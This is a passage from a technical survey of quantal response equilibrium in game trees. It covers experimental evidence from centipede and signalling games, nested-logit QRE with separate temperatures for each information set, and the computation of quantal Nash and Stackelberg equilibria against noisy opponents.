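This limit also fails normal-form perfection, which looks like a weaker requirement. A strategy profile is ε-normal-form perfect if every plan has positive probability and every plan that is not a best response has probability at most ε. A normal-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. In each of these profiles player 1 sometimes continues, so Bad is strictly worse than Good and has probability at most ε. In the limit, player 2 must therefore choose Good and player 1 must continue. The plan QRE limit does not meet this condition, which supports the statement by Hou and colleagues that limits of the standard logit equilibrium need not be normal-form perfect.

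Agent QRE avoids this problem here only because player 2 observes the first move. If the game is redrawn so that player 2 commits to Good or Bad without knowing whether player 1 has stopped, the reduced normal form is unchanged. Player 2's information set now contains a node for each of player 1's choices, so play always reaches it, and the advantage of Good on arrival is c, exactly as in plan QRE. The agent QRE of the redrawn tree is therefore the plan QRE in the table, and its principal branch ends at Stop. This outcome is a sequential equilibrium of the redrawn tree because player 2 is certain that player 1 has stopped and is indifferent between Good and Bad. So the failure of invariance persists in the limit, and limits of agent QRE need not be normal-form perfect either. Sequential equilibrium and normal-form perfection impose different conditions. Even for Selten's perfect equilibrium,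 *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* notes that a tree and its normal form can have different sets of perfect equilibria, and neither set need contain the other.

One repair is to stop the opponents' mistakes from vanishing too quickly. Hou and colleagues use Cao and co-workers' modified logit equilibrium, in which players evaluate their plans against opponents who put a small extra probability on every plan. The extra probability is proportional to a parameter t that runs from 1 down to 0, while the precision λ is exp(1/t − 1) − 1. As t goes to 0, both the extra probability and the logit noise vanish, but the extra probability falls only like 1/log λ. In the game above, player 2 then assigns Continue a probability of at least some constant times t. Precision multiplied by that probability grows without limit, so player 2 chooses Good almost surely and player 1 continues.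 Hou and colleagues show that every limit of the modified equilibrium is normal-form perfect in any finite game with perfect recall.

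## What laboratory games show about noisy play in game trees

Most tests of agent QRE use the centipede game, which Rosenthal devised to show how implausible backward induction becomes when a game has many stages. Two players alternate. The player to move can take, which ends the game and gives that player the larger of two amounts, or pass, which doubles both amounts and swaps them between the players. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran a four-move version with these endings:

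| Ending | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

A six-move version continued the doubling, up to $25.60 and $6.40 if nobody took.

At move 4, player 2 gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing. A player 1 who expects player 2 to take should take at move 3, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so in every Nash equilibrium player 1 takes at the first move. In the laboratory, player 1 did so in 7% of 281 four-move games and in 2 of 281 six-move games.

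### Why a few late mistakes make early passing pay

Agent QRE can be solved backwards here because both players see every move. The best-fitting precision in the four-move game is 1.70 per dollar. At move 4, taking is worth $1.60 more than passing, so player 2 takes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.70 × 1.60)) = 0.938. At move 3, player 1 compares $1.60 from taking with 0.938 × $0.80 + 0.062 × $6.40 = $1.15 from passing, and takes with probability 0.68. At move 2, passing is worth $1.26 to player 2 and taking only $0.80. At move 1, passing is worth $1.06 to player 1 and taking $0.40. A selfish player who knows that others occasionally err should therefore pass early on, and noise in the model affects the first move mainly by creating this incentive.

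The noisy Nash model, a cruder alternative, mixes the Nash choice with uniform play. The Nash choice is to take at every decision, so the model can never predict a take rate below one half, and its best fit has players taking or passing with equal probability at every move. Zauner (1999), in *A Payoff Uncertainty Explanation of Results in Experimental Centipede Games*, instead added normally distributed disturbances to the players' payoffs, which also gives a quantal response model, but with probit noise rather than logit. The 1992 paper had attributed passing to a small amount of altruism.

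*Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) compares these accounts. The last column below gives the probabilities for a population in which a few players always pass, the rest make logit choices, and everyone updates their beliefs about the opponent after each pass. McKelvey and Palfrey corrected this column after James Friedman and Claudio Mezzetti found errors in it.

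| Game and move | Decisions | Observed take rate | Agent QRE | Zauner | Logit choice plus always-passers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move, 1 | 281 | 0.071 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.085 |
| Four-move, 2 | 261 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.314 |
| Four-move, 3 | 161 | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.779 |
| Four-move, 4 | 57 | 0.754 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Six-move, 1 | 281 | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
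| Six-move, 2 | 279 | 0.065 | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.057 |
| Six-move, 3 | 261 | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.215 | 0.088 |
| Six-move, 4 | 205 | 0.527 | 0.478 | 0.436 | 0.535 |
| Six-move, 5 | 97 | 0.732 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.871 |
| Six-move, 6 | 26 | 0.846 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.931 |

The erratum lists 0.527 for the fifth move of the long game, the same value as in the line above. By its own counts, 97 players reached that move and 26 passed, so the share who did not pass is 0.732. This matches the figure in the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues.

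Fit is measured by the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the observed choices. Values closer to zero are better. The values for the four-move and six-move games are −527 and −797 for noisy Nash, −425 and −534 for agent QRE, −418 and −506 for Zauner's model, and −403 and −454 for the model with always-passers. A model with a separately fitted probability for every move would reach −382 and −424.

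The large gap between noisy Nash and agent QRE is informative because both models have one parameter and allow mistakes, but only agent QRE lets the chance of a mistake depend on how much it reduces the player's payoff and lets players anticipate each other's mistakes. The comparison with Zauner's model is much less informative because its predictions never differ from those of agent QRE by more than 0.05. These data therefore provide little basis for distinguishing players who make mistakes from players whose payoffs include something the experimenter cannot see.

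Agent QRE fails mainly at the start of the game. It predicts that about 24% of first movers take. In the six-move game, its log-likelihood is 110 points below that of the best possible fit, and the first two moves account for 100 of those points.

### Stakes and altruism

A second failure is that the estimated precision drops from 1.70 per dollar in the short game to 0.61 in the long one. The ranges McKelvey and Palfrey report around the two estimates, 1.54 to 1.87 and 0.55 to 0.64, do not overlap.

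The last four moves of the six-move game are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four, and agent QRE predictions at those moves do not depend on earlier play. At a constant precision of 1.70, the predicted take rates are 0.67, 0.93, 0.996 and almost 1. The observed rates were 0.21, 0.53, 0.73 and 0.85. These are higher than at the corresponding moves of the four-move game, so subjects may well have responded to the larger stakes, but much less than the logit rule predicts. Later experiments with potential payoffs of thousands of dollars also found higher take rates, though Goeree and colleagues note that first movers still took much less often than Nash equilibrium predicts.

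Goeree and colleagues replace the logit rule with a power rule, in which each option's weight is its expected payoff raised to the power λ. Choices then depend on ratios of payoffs, so multiplying all the stakes by four doesn't change the predictions. With a single exponent of 1.16 for both games, the predicted take rates are 0.16, 0.27, 0.37 and 0.69 in the short game. In the long game they are 0.05 and 0.10, followed by the same four rates. These figures imply a combined log-likelihood of about −921, compared with −959 for logit with a separate precision for each game. The power rule fits better with one parameter than logit does with two, which suggests that much of the misfit comes from the logit formula rather than the equilibrium assumption. However, the power rule still wrongly predicts that stakes have no effect.

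The corrected tables support a weaker conclusion than McKelvey and Palfrey's 1998 claim that agent QRE can account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism. Letting 4% of players in the short game and 3% in the long game always pass improves the log-likelihood by 22 and 80 points respectively, a large gain for one extra parameter. The estimated precision of the other players roughly doubles, to 3.31 and 1.33, so part of what looked like noise in the simpler model came from a few players who always passed.

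Other experiments point to both causes. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, kept the total payoff fixed, so passing could not make the pair better off and the Nash outcome was also the fair one. Subjects still often failed to reach it, which altruism cannot easily explain. Healy's *Epistemic Experiments*, which asked subjects about their preferences and beliefs, reports that selfish players passed early because they correctly expected altruistic opponents to pass back. This is better evidence for altruism than any comparison of how well models fit, because Healy measured beliefs rather than inferring them from choices.

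Behaviour also changes with experience. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the original design over ten rounds with anonymous matching and found that play moved somewhat faster towards taking immediately. A single precision parameter fitted to all rounds averages over this change.

### Signals and the inferences drawn from them

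Signalling games can test what agent QRE implies about beliefs, which the centipede game cannot do because it has no hidden information. In a signalling game, a sender learns their own type and chooses a message, and a receiver who sees the message but not the type chooses an action. These games often have several sequential equilibria, which differ in what the receiver would infer from a message that no type sends in equilibrium. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rejects an equilibrium that survives only because the receiver would attribute such a message to a type that could not gain by sending it.

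Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, designed games with both a more refined and a less refined equilibrium. They ran 13 sessions with students at Caltech, Pennsylvania and Arizona and with technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Six subjects at a time formed new anonymous pairs each period, usually for ten periods per game, and earned 25 cents a point.

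The fourth game tests the intuitive criterion. The sender has two equally likely types and three messages. In one equilibrium both types send message 2, and type 1 earns three points while type 2 earns two. Type 1 could earn at most two points by sending message 1, but type 2 could earn three. Under the criterion, the receiver should therefore attribute message 1 to type 2, and the best reply to that belief makes message 1 more profitable for type 2. This rules out the equilibrium on message 2 and leaves one in which both types send message 1.

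In periods 6 to 10, 68% of outcomes matched the intuitive equilibrium and 3% the other one. The criterion seems to do well here, but both equilibria require the two types to send the same message, and the subjects did not. An agent QRE with a precision of 1.5 per point shows a similar separation:

| Sender | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, observed | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
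| Type 1, agent QRE | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Type 2, observed | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Type 2, agent QRE | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

At this precision, a type 2 sender loses 1.60 points by switching from message 1 to message 2, while a type 1 sender loses only 0.11, so type 1 departs from message 1 far more often. The type 2 row is a weak test of the model because 1.5 was chosen to match it. The type 1 row is a stronger test, and there the model gets the frequency of message 1 about right but puts most of the remaining probability on the wrong message. A precision of 1.5 per point equals 6 per dollar, several times the centipede estimates, so the precision does not carry over between these experiments either.

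Across the other games, no refinement reliably predicts play. Banks and colleagues found the sequential equilibrium in 73% of late outcomes of their third game and a Nash equilibrium that is not sequential in 22%. In the seventh game, the less refined of two equilibria occurred in 43% of late outcomes and the more refined in 20%. Senders tended to choose the equilibrium message that gave their own type a higher payoff. Several simple rules, such as maximising the worst possible payoff, explained the remaining deviations poorly.

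Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, tested the refinements more directly by changing the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria or the refinements each one satisfied. Play still adjusted differently, with the less refined equilibrium observed more often under some payoffs and the more refined one under others. The intuitive criterion cannot explain this, because it considers only whether a type could gain from a message. In agent QRE, the size of the possible gain or loss determines how often each type sends the message by mistake, and therefore what the receiver infers from it. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the equilibrium selected by logit agent QRE predicted the patterns in both sets of experiments, including cases where it conflicts with the intuitive criterion.

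These results are evidence against the standard refinements, but they do not single out agent QRE, since learning can also depend on the size of payoffs. Brandts and Holt had conjectured that the way subjects form beliefs over repeated play could lead them to the less refined equilibrium. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* found that their account captures the direction in which subjects switch strategies but not the rate. A richer learning model predicts the rate better, while an equilibrium model makes no prediction about it.

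### The same game presented differently

Agent QRE's most distinctive prediction is that invariance fails. In *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson gave subjects two-person games both as trees and as tables. Every game had the same equilibrium outcomes, yet the presentation significantly affected which strategies subjects chose. McKelvey and Palfrey matched findings from this experiment with agent QRE.

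A presentation effect alone does not favour agent QRE over other theories that violate invariance. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared agent QRE with one such theory, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy. In that theory, level-0 players choose uniformly at random. Players at each higher level best-respond to a mixture of the levels below and update their beliefs about the opponent's level as play unfolds.

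Hu and colleagues had 192 participants at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, play six different six-move centipede games, each in three forms. In the first, players moved in turn. In the second, each player committed in advance to an action at each of their three moves, so each had eight possible plans. In the third, each player chose among the four reduced plans: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never.

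A player who chooses at random takes at the first opportunity with probability 1/2 in sequential play and under commitment to full plans, but with probability 1/4 under reduced plans. The cognitive hierarchy model builds on these random players, so it predicts later endings with reduced plans and no difference between the other two forms. Agent QRE also predicts later endings with reduced plans when precision is very low. At any positive precision, it also predicts a difference between sequential play and commitment to full plans, generally with earlier endings in sequential play, because commitment weights payoffs by the probability of reaching each decision node and sequential play does not.

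On average, games ended at stage 3.86 in both sequential play and full plans, and at stage 4.00 with reduced plans, where 7 means that nobody took. Reduced plans differed from each of the other forms by a statistically significant but small margin, about a seventh of a stage. Sequential play and full plans differed significantly in only one of the six games, where sequential play ended earlier, as agent QRE predicts. The evidence from this comparison leans towards the cognitive hierarchy, but the null results in the other five games count against agent QRE only to the extent that it predicts a large effect there. Participants always played the sequential form last, so experience could have masked a difference.

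The statistical fits favour agent QRE over the cognitive hierarchy with exact best responses. The table also includes a hybrid in which the cognitive hierarchy's higher-level players make logit choices:

| Form of the game | Agent QRE | Cognitive hierarchy | Hybrid | Agent QRE precision, per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential play | −975 | −1009 | −920 | 0.013 |
| Full plans | −1789 | −1939 | −1786 | 0.019 |
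| Reduced plans | −1194 | −1311 | −1166 | 0.015 |
| All data | −3986 | −4270 | −3927 | 0.015 |

Agent QRE fits better than the plain cognitive hierarchy in every form, although both models have one parameter. The hybrid has two parameters and fits best, but with full plans its advantage over agent QRE is not significant.

Agent QRE's precision also varies with how the game is presented. Fitting the three forms separately adds two parameters and improves the total log-likelihood by 28, although this somewhat overstates the evidence because the same people made repeated choices. The single estimate for all three forms is 0.015 per point. At two cents a point, that is 0.75 per dollar, close to the 0.61 from the original six-move game.

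Hu and colleagues chose three games in which the plain cognitive hierarchy model predicted large presentation effects and three in which it predicted small ones. The observed effects did not follow this division. Refitting the hybrid model to data from 16 pilot participants produced a different division, which matched the results. This supports the hybrid less strongly than an advance prediction would, because the refit came after the main results had contradicted the first model.

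Earlier evidence on presentation is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite García-Pola and co-workers, who found that three of four centipede games ended earlier under sequential play. They also cite a survey by Brandts and Charness of 29 comparisons across many kinds of game, of which 16 showed no difference, four showed a clear difference and nine gave mixed results. In *Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, subjects passed more when the experimenters made the payoffs harder to read. The tree had not changed, so agent QRE with a fixed precision predicts no effect. Lowering the precision would not necessarily raise predicted passing, because half of first movers take when choices are completely random.

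### Players of unequal skill

All these fits assume that everyone has the same precision, which can distort the estimate. Suppose half the players choose at random and the other half have a precision of 4 per dollar. When one of two actions is better by ten cents, 55% of players choose it, so fitting a common precision gives 1.98 per dollar. When the difference is $1, 74% choose the better action and the fitted precision is 1.05. At $10, 75% choose it and the fitted precision is 0.11. The fitted precision falls as the stakes rise, even though each player's precision stays the same.

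The change between the four-move and six-move centipede games is in this direction. It does not prove that skill varied, because the power rule also implies a lower logit precision at higher stakes. But *Quantal Response* reports a general version of the problem from a companion paper, in which fitting one logit precision to a mixed population biases the estimate downwards and makes players look less rational than they are on average.

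Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium lets precision differ between individuals. Rogers and colleagues (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, found significant evidence that choices respond to payoffs, and evidence of heterogeneity in some games. In experiments where each group member decides whether to bear a cost to benefit everyone, Goeree and colleagues report that volunteering rates varied between individuals about ten times as much as chance would produce among identical players. A model with a distribution of individual characteristics reproduced this spread, which average choice frequencies alone would not have revealed.

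When players differ in skill, they can also learn about each other's skill from earlier moves in the game tree. In the agent QRE fitted to the four-move centipede game, passing is the better choice at moves 1 and 2 and the worse choice at moves 3 and 4. An early pass is therefore mild evidence that the opponent is careful, while a late pass is evidence that the opponent is not.

In the model with always-passers, 4% of players in the four-move game always pass, but by the last move they make up 5.8% of the remaining player 2s, because others have dropped out by taking. A player 1 who updates for this takes at move 3 with probability 0.81. With the other parameters unchanged, a player 1 who still believed the figure was 4% would take with probability 0.86.

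Players may also misjudge others' skill, and Goeree and colleagues cite some evidence that people underestimate how sophisticated others are. Rogers and colleagues found signs of such downward-looking beliefs in some of their games, and showed that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a heterogeneous quantal response model with these beliefs. The hybrid model in the 2025 centipede study adds both unequal sophistication and underestimation of opponents to logit choice. Hu and colleagues attribute its advantage over agent QRE to incorrect beliefs, but they did not fit a model with unequal precision and correct beliefs, which might explain some of the same improvement.

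## Giving each information set its own noise parameter

A single temperature cannot describe a player whose care varies between decisions, such as someone who plays the opening of a game out of habit but thinks hard near the end, or who handles strong cards well and weak ones badly. For two-player zero-sum games, Ling and colleagues (2019) introduced nested-logit QRE, which extends plan QRE by giving every information set h its own temperature τ_h. The name comes from a model of consumer choice that corrects a defect in the logit rule.

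### Red buses and blue buses

Suppose a traveller can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus, and values all three equally. The logit rule gives each a probability of 1/3. But the colour of a bus should make no difference, so one would expect 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. The logit rule goes wrong because it makes the odds between any two options depend only on the payoffs of those two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The car and the red bus are equally likely to be chosen whether or not a blue bus exists, so under the logit rule, painting half the red buses blue lowers the car's probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

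The nested logit model puts similar options into groups, or nests. Here the traveller chooses between car and bus at temperature τ₁, and then between the colours at temperature τ₂. In the choice between car and bus, the bus nest counts as a single option worth

V = τ₂ log Σ_b exp(U(b)/τ₂), summed over the buses b.

If both buses have payoff U, then V = U + τ₂ log 2, so the probability of taking the car is 1/(1 + 2^(τ₂/τ₁)). *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* interprets the extra τ₂ log 2 as the gain from being able to pick the best option in the nest.

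| τ₂/τ₁ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.444 |

When the ratio τ₂/τ₁ is 1, the model is ordinary logit. When it is below 1, the traveller chooses as if the two buses' payoff disturbances had correlation 1 − (τ₂/τ₁)², so a traveller who overrates the red bus on a given morning tends to overrate the blue one too. As the ratio approaches 0, the buses share a single disturbance, and the traveller weighs them against the car as one option.

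Ling and colleagues apply nests to games in two ways. The information sets of the tree form nests, because each one groups the plans that pass through it. The analyst can also insert an artificial information set, such as "car or bus", to group similar actions within one decision. This insertion affects play only when temperatures differ, because at equal temperatures the model reduces to plan QRE, which depends only on the reduced normal form. Nested-logit QRE therefore lacks plan QRE's invariance, and the analyst must choose the grouping in advance.

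### The equilibrium as a saddle point

Let player 1 maximise and player 2 minimise player 1's expected payoff xᵀAy, where x and y are their realization plans. The nested-logit QRE is the solution of

max over x, min over y: xᵀAy + Σ_h τ_h x(h)H(p(· | h)) − Σ_k τ_k y(k)H(p(· | k)),

where h runs over player 1's information sets and k over player 2's, subject to the flow constraints Ex = e and Fy = f. The entropy terms are dilated entropy with a separate weight at each information set. If all the weights are equal, this is the min-max problem for plan QRE, as Ling and colleagues had shown in 2018.

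A solution exists because the objective is continuous, concave in x and convex in y, and the realization plans form closed, bounded, convex sets. Averaging two of player 1's realization plans gives a plan whose choice probabilities at each information set are a weighted average of the original ones. The objective is concave in x because the entropy of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the entropies.

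The solution is unique if every τ_h is positive. Two different realization plans must first diverge at an information set that both reach with the same positive probability but where they choose differently. There the entropy of the averaged choice is strictly higher than the average of the two entropies, so the objective is strictly concave in x. By the same argument, it is strictly convex in y. In a zero-sum problem, player 1's half of one solution and player 2's half of another also form a solution. If two solutions had different x, player 1 would therefore have two best replies to the same y, which strict concavity rules out.

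Outside two-player zero-sum games, each player still has a unique response to the others, but the equilibrium itself need not be unique.

To find player 1's response to a fixed y, note that everything player 1 earns at and below h, entropy included, is proportional to x(h). The best choice probabilities at h therefore do not depend on how often player 1 gets there, and one can solve the tree from the bottom up. The recursion is the one for plan QRE with τ_h in place of τ:

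V(h) = τ_h log Σ_a exp(Q(h, a)/τ_h)

p(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a)/τ_h) / Σ_b exp(Q(h, b)/τ_h).

Q(h, a) is again the reach-weighted payoff of action a, including the soft values V of the player's next information sets. A downward pass then multiplies the choice probabilities along each path to recover x. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*, prove a similar bottom-up separation for smoothing functions other than entropy.

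Weights that differ between information sets were used before 2019. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (2017) chose them to make Nash equilibrium solvers faster, which requires a guaranteed amount of curvature as well as strict concavity. The explicit curvature bound of Farina and colleagues is positive only if each information set's weight is more than twice the total weight of the information sets that directly follow any one of its actions. Equal temperatures fail this condition if a player ever moves twice in a row, but the equilibrium is still unique.

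### When later decisions are noisier

Economists usually derive nested logit from random-utility maximisation, in which the player adds a random disturbance to each option's payoff and chooses the option with the highest total. This derivation works only if the temperature within a nest is no higher than the temperature of the choice between nests.

The bus example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let the car be worth 3 and each bus 0, with τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 3. The traveller takes the red bus 14% of the time. If the blue bus improves from 0 to 1, the red bus's share rises to 17%, because the traveller is now more likely to choose a bus and the noisy choice of colour often leads to the red one. Random-utility maximisation with a fixed distribution of disturbances cannot produce this, because improving the blue bus can never raise another option's share.

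In a game tree, a player chooses among whole plans, and a plan may need instructions for several parallel information sets, such as one for each card. Ling and colleagues show that nested logit can model this choice if the player settles the instructions one information set at a time. The order does not affect the probabilities, because the payoffs of the separate instructions add up. Suppose the player always settles the open information set with the highest temperature. If no information set has a higher temperature than the player's own previous one on the same path, temperatures never rise from one step to the next, and the result is consistent with random-utility maximisation. In the bluffing game, any positive temperatures for High and Low meet this condition because neither decision follows the other.

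The saddle point exists and is unique whether or not the temperatures pass this test. A player whose choices get noisier towards the end of a game therefore still has a well-defined equilibrium strategy, but that strategy needs a different justification, such as a cost of controlling one's choices that increases with depth.

### Why rescaling the payoffs is not enough

Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as halving every temperature, but a change of payoffs cannot always replace separate temperatures. Ling and colleagues show this using rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, so the limitation arises even in a game where each player moves only once.

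Suppose a win with rock pays 3 and any other win pays 1, with the loser paying the winner. The rules treat both players alike. If they also have the same temperature, exchanging their strategies turns one equilibrium into another, and since the equilibrium is unique, both must play the same way. This remains true if one rescales the payoffs or changes the reward for any winning action, provided that the rules stay the same for both. Different temperatures break the symmetry:

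| Player | Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, equal skill | 1 | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.174 |
| Stronger | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.415 | 0.099 |
| Weaker | 2 | 0.343 | 0.441 | 0.216 |

Dividing each player's payoffs by that player's own temperature would reproduce the last two rows, but the resulting game is no longer zero-sum.

The argument depends on symmetry. Without it, a zero-sum payoff table can reproduce any pair of fully mixed strategies at temperature 1. If the row player uses row i with probability x_i and the column player uses column j with probability y_j, setting the row player's payoff in cell (i, j) to log x_i − log y_j reproduces both strategies. An analyst who does not know the payoffs therefore cannot infer temperatures from one pair of strategies. Separate temperatures add testable predictions only when the payoffs are known or restricted by a condition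 such as symmetry.

Giving each player one temperature is simpler than giving one to each information set. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) does this for large zero-sum games with random payoff tables, and uses methods from statistical physics to predict the typical value of the game from the two temperatures.

### What a temperature means on arrival

The number τ_h does not directly measure how careful a player is at h. As in plan QRE, reach weighting means that a player who has arrived chooses at

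effective temperature at h = τ_h / R(h),

where R(h) is the probability that chance and the other players allow play to reach h. This holds at earlier decisions as well as at the player's last one, because dividing the recursion by R(h) gives

V(h)/R(h) = (τ_h/R(h)) log Σ_a exp((Q(h, a)/R(h)) / (τ_h/R(h))),

and Q(h, a)/R(h) is the payoff of a conditional on arrival, with soft continuation values.

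If all three temperatures in the bluffing game are 1, player 1 chooses at an effective temperature of 2 with either card. Player 2 faces a bet with probability 0.656 in equilibrium, and so chooses at an effective temperature of 1.52.

Comparisons between stages of a game need the same correction. Suppose each stage reveals one of ten equally likely cards. R(h) then falls tenfold per stage, so τ_h also falls tenfold per stage for a player who is equally careful at every stage once they reach it. If uncorrected values of τ_h were used to measure skill, the player would appear to improve dramatically as the game goes on.

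Agent QRE can also have separate temperatures, with θ_h replacing τ in the choice rule of the agent at h. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives all agents of the same player a shared temperature. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) uses one temperature for all agents. It notes that with a single player, agent QRE is the fixed point of expected SARSA, a learning method that values each action by what the learner's current policy would earn afterwards.

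Fixed values of τ_h do not reproduce agent QRE with fixed values of θ_h, because R(h) depends on how the opponents play. To match agent QRE in the bluffing game when every θ_h is 1, player 1 needs τ = 0.5 with each card and player 2 needs τ = 0.736. The ratio of player 2's τ to player 1's is then 1.47, but it must be 1.37 when every θ_h is 0.1 and close to 1 when play is almost random. The required ratio also changes with the cost of folding.

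In some trees, no choice of positive temperatures makes agent QRE and nested-logit QRE give the same probabilities. In the earlier single-player example, the player chooses Out, or chooses In and then Left or Right. Out and Left have a payoff of 1, and Right has a payoff of 0. Agent QRE gives Out a probability above one half because the first agent allows for a later mistake. In nested-logit QRE, the soft value of In is τ log(exp(1/τ) + 1), where τ is the temperature of the later choice. This value is always above 1, so Out has a probability below one half.

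The choice of model therefore matters more than the number of temperatures. θ_h directly measures how carefully people act once they face a decision. The model with τ_h has a unique equilibrium that can be found by solving a single optimisation problem, but a researcher who wants to interpret τ_h must also report R(h).

### One careful player and one noisy one

An AI system that plays against people may make almost no mistakes while its opponents make many. In a zero-sum game, nested-logit QRE can model this by letting the careful player's temperatures go to zero. A saddle point still exists and the noisy player's strategy is still unique, but the careful player may have several optimal strategies.

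*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) calls this type of solution, in which one player best-responds and the other responds noisily, a quantal Nash equilibrium. It proves that finding one is PPAD-hard for tables with arbitrary payoffs, which means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player table. The zero-sum case with logit noise over plans avoids this difficulty because it is a convex-concave problem.

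In game trees, Milec and colleagues' noisy player weights payoffs by R(h), as plan QRE does, but uses ordinary continuation values, as agent QRE does. They chose this weighting because their algorithm needs a response even at information sets that the opponent never lets play reach. Payoffs conditional on arrival are undefined there, while reach-weighted payoffs are all zero and give uniform play. The drawback is that an opponent can push the noisy player toward uniform play at an information set by rarely letting play reach it.

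None of these differences affects player 2 in the bluffing game, because player 2 moves only once. If player 2 has temperature 1 and player 1 makes no mistakes, player 1 always bets with High. With Low, player 1 gains by bluffing more as long as player 2 calls less than two-thirds of the time. Player 2 reaches that rate only when player 1 bluffs with 80% of Low cards. Player 1 then wins 1/3 on average, the same as in Nash equilibrium, even though it is best-responding to a noisy opponent.

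### Committing to a strategy against a noisy opponent

Player 1 does better by taking into account how player 2 will react. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, the follower observes it and responds noisily, and the leader chooses the commitment with the highest resulting payoff. The table compares strategies for player 1 against the same noisy player 2:

| Player 1 | Low bets | Player 2 calls | Player 1 wins |
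|---|---|---|---|
| Also noisy, temperature 1 | 0.526 | 0.598 | 0.075 |
| Plays the Nash strategy | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Quantal Nash equilibrium | 0.795 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Best commitment | 0.56 | 0.584 | 0.361 |

At the best commitment, bluffing with Low earns −0.75 and folding earns −1, so a player who took the calling rate as given would bluff more. The leader does not, because more bluffing would raise the calling rate.

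In a zero-sum table, the two leaders' problems differ by a single term. In the quantal Nash equilibrium, player 1 maximises expected payoff minus τ times the entropy of player 2's response. That objective is the minimum of a family of linear functions, one for each strategy of player 2, so it is concave and any local maximum is global. The committing leader maximises expected payoff alone, and adding back the entropy term can destroy the concavity. Milec and colleagues give a zero-sum table with two rows and four columns in which the leader's payoff has three peaks, and the quantal Nash equilibrium is at the lowest. They also prove that for any logit precision there are zero-sum tables where a leader earns more against the noisy player with the Nash strategy than with the quantal Nash one. The best commitment can even include an action that is worse than another whatever the follower does,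 because including it leads the follower to make more mistakes.

A game written as a table always has a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, since the leader's payoff is a continuous function on a closed, bounded set. In a game tree with hidden information, finding one is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for all trees in polynomial time unless P = NP. Milec and colleagues prove this for zero-sum games by encoding the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. The leader assigns each number to a group, and the follower picks a group and pays the leader its sum. The follower usually picks the smaller sum, so the leader does best by making the sums equal. A side game stops the leader from merely equalizing the expected sums by assigning every number to each group with probability one half. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form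 Games*, Černý, Lisý and colleagues use logical satisfiability to prove NP-hardness for followers who make a separate noisy choice at each information set.

The leader also needs a good estimate of the follower's noise. In an example from Černý and colleagues, the leader should always choose one action if the follower's precision is 0.33 and always choose the other if it is 0.83. A range of mixtures is optimal against a perfectly rational follower, but those at one end of the range give the leader close to the worst possible payoff at either precision. *Actions Speak What You Want* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2023) studies a leader who must estimate the response rule from the follower's actions without seeing the follower's payoffs. The follower in that paper maximises payoff plus entropy over the whole game, so its continuation values are soft.

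As the follower's noise vanishes, the leader's best payoff approaches the classical Stackelberg value, provided the leader can get arbitrarily close to that value with commitments to which the follower has a unique best response. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) states this mild condition for payoff tables. The payoff need not approach the value steadily. In the paper's cybersecurity games, where a defender places decoys and an attacker picks a target, the defender does worst against an attacker with a precision of about 0.5. In a zero-sum game, a noisy follower could never push the leader below the classical value, because the leader's Nash strategy guarantees that value against any response.

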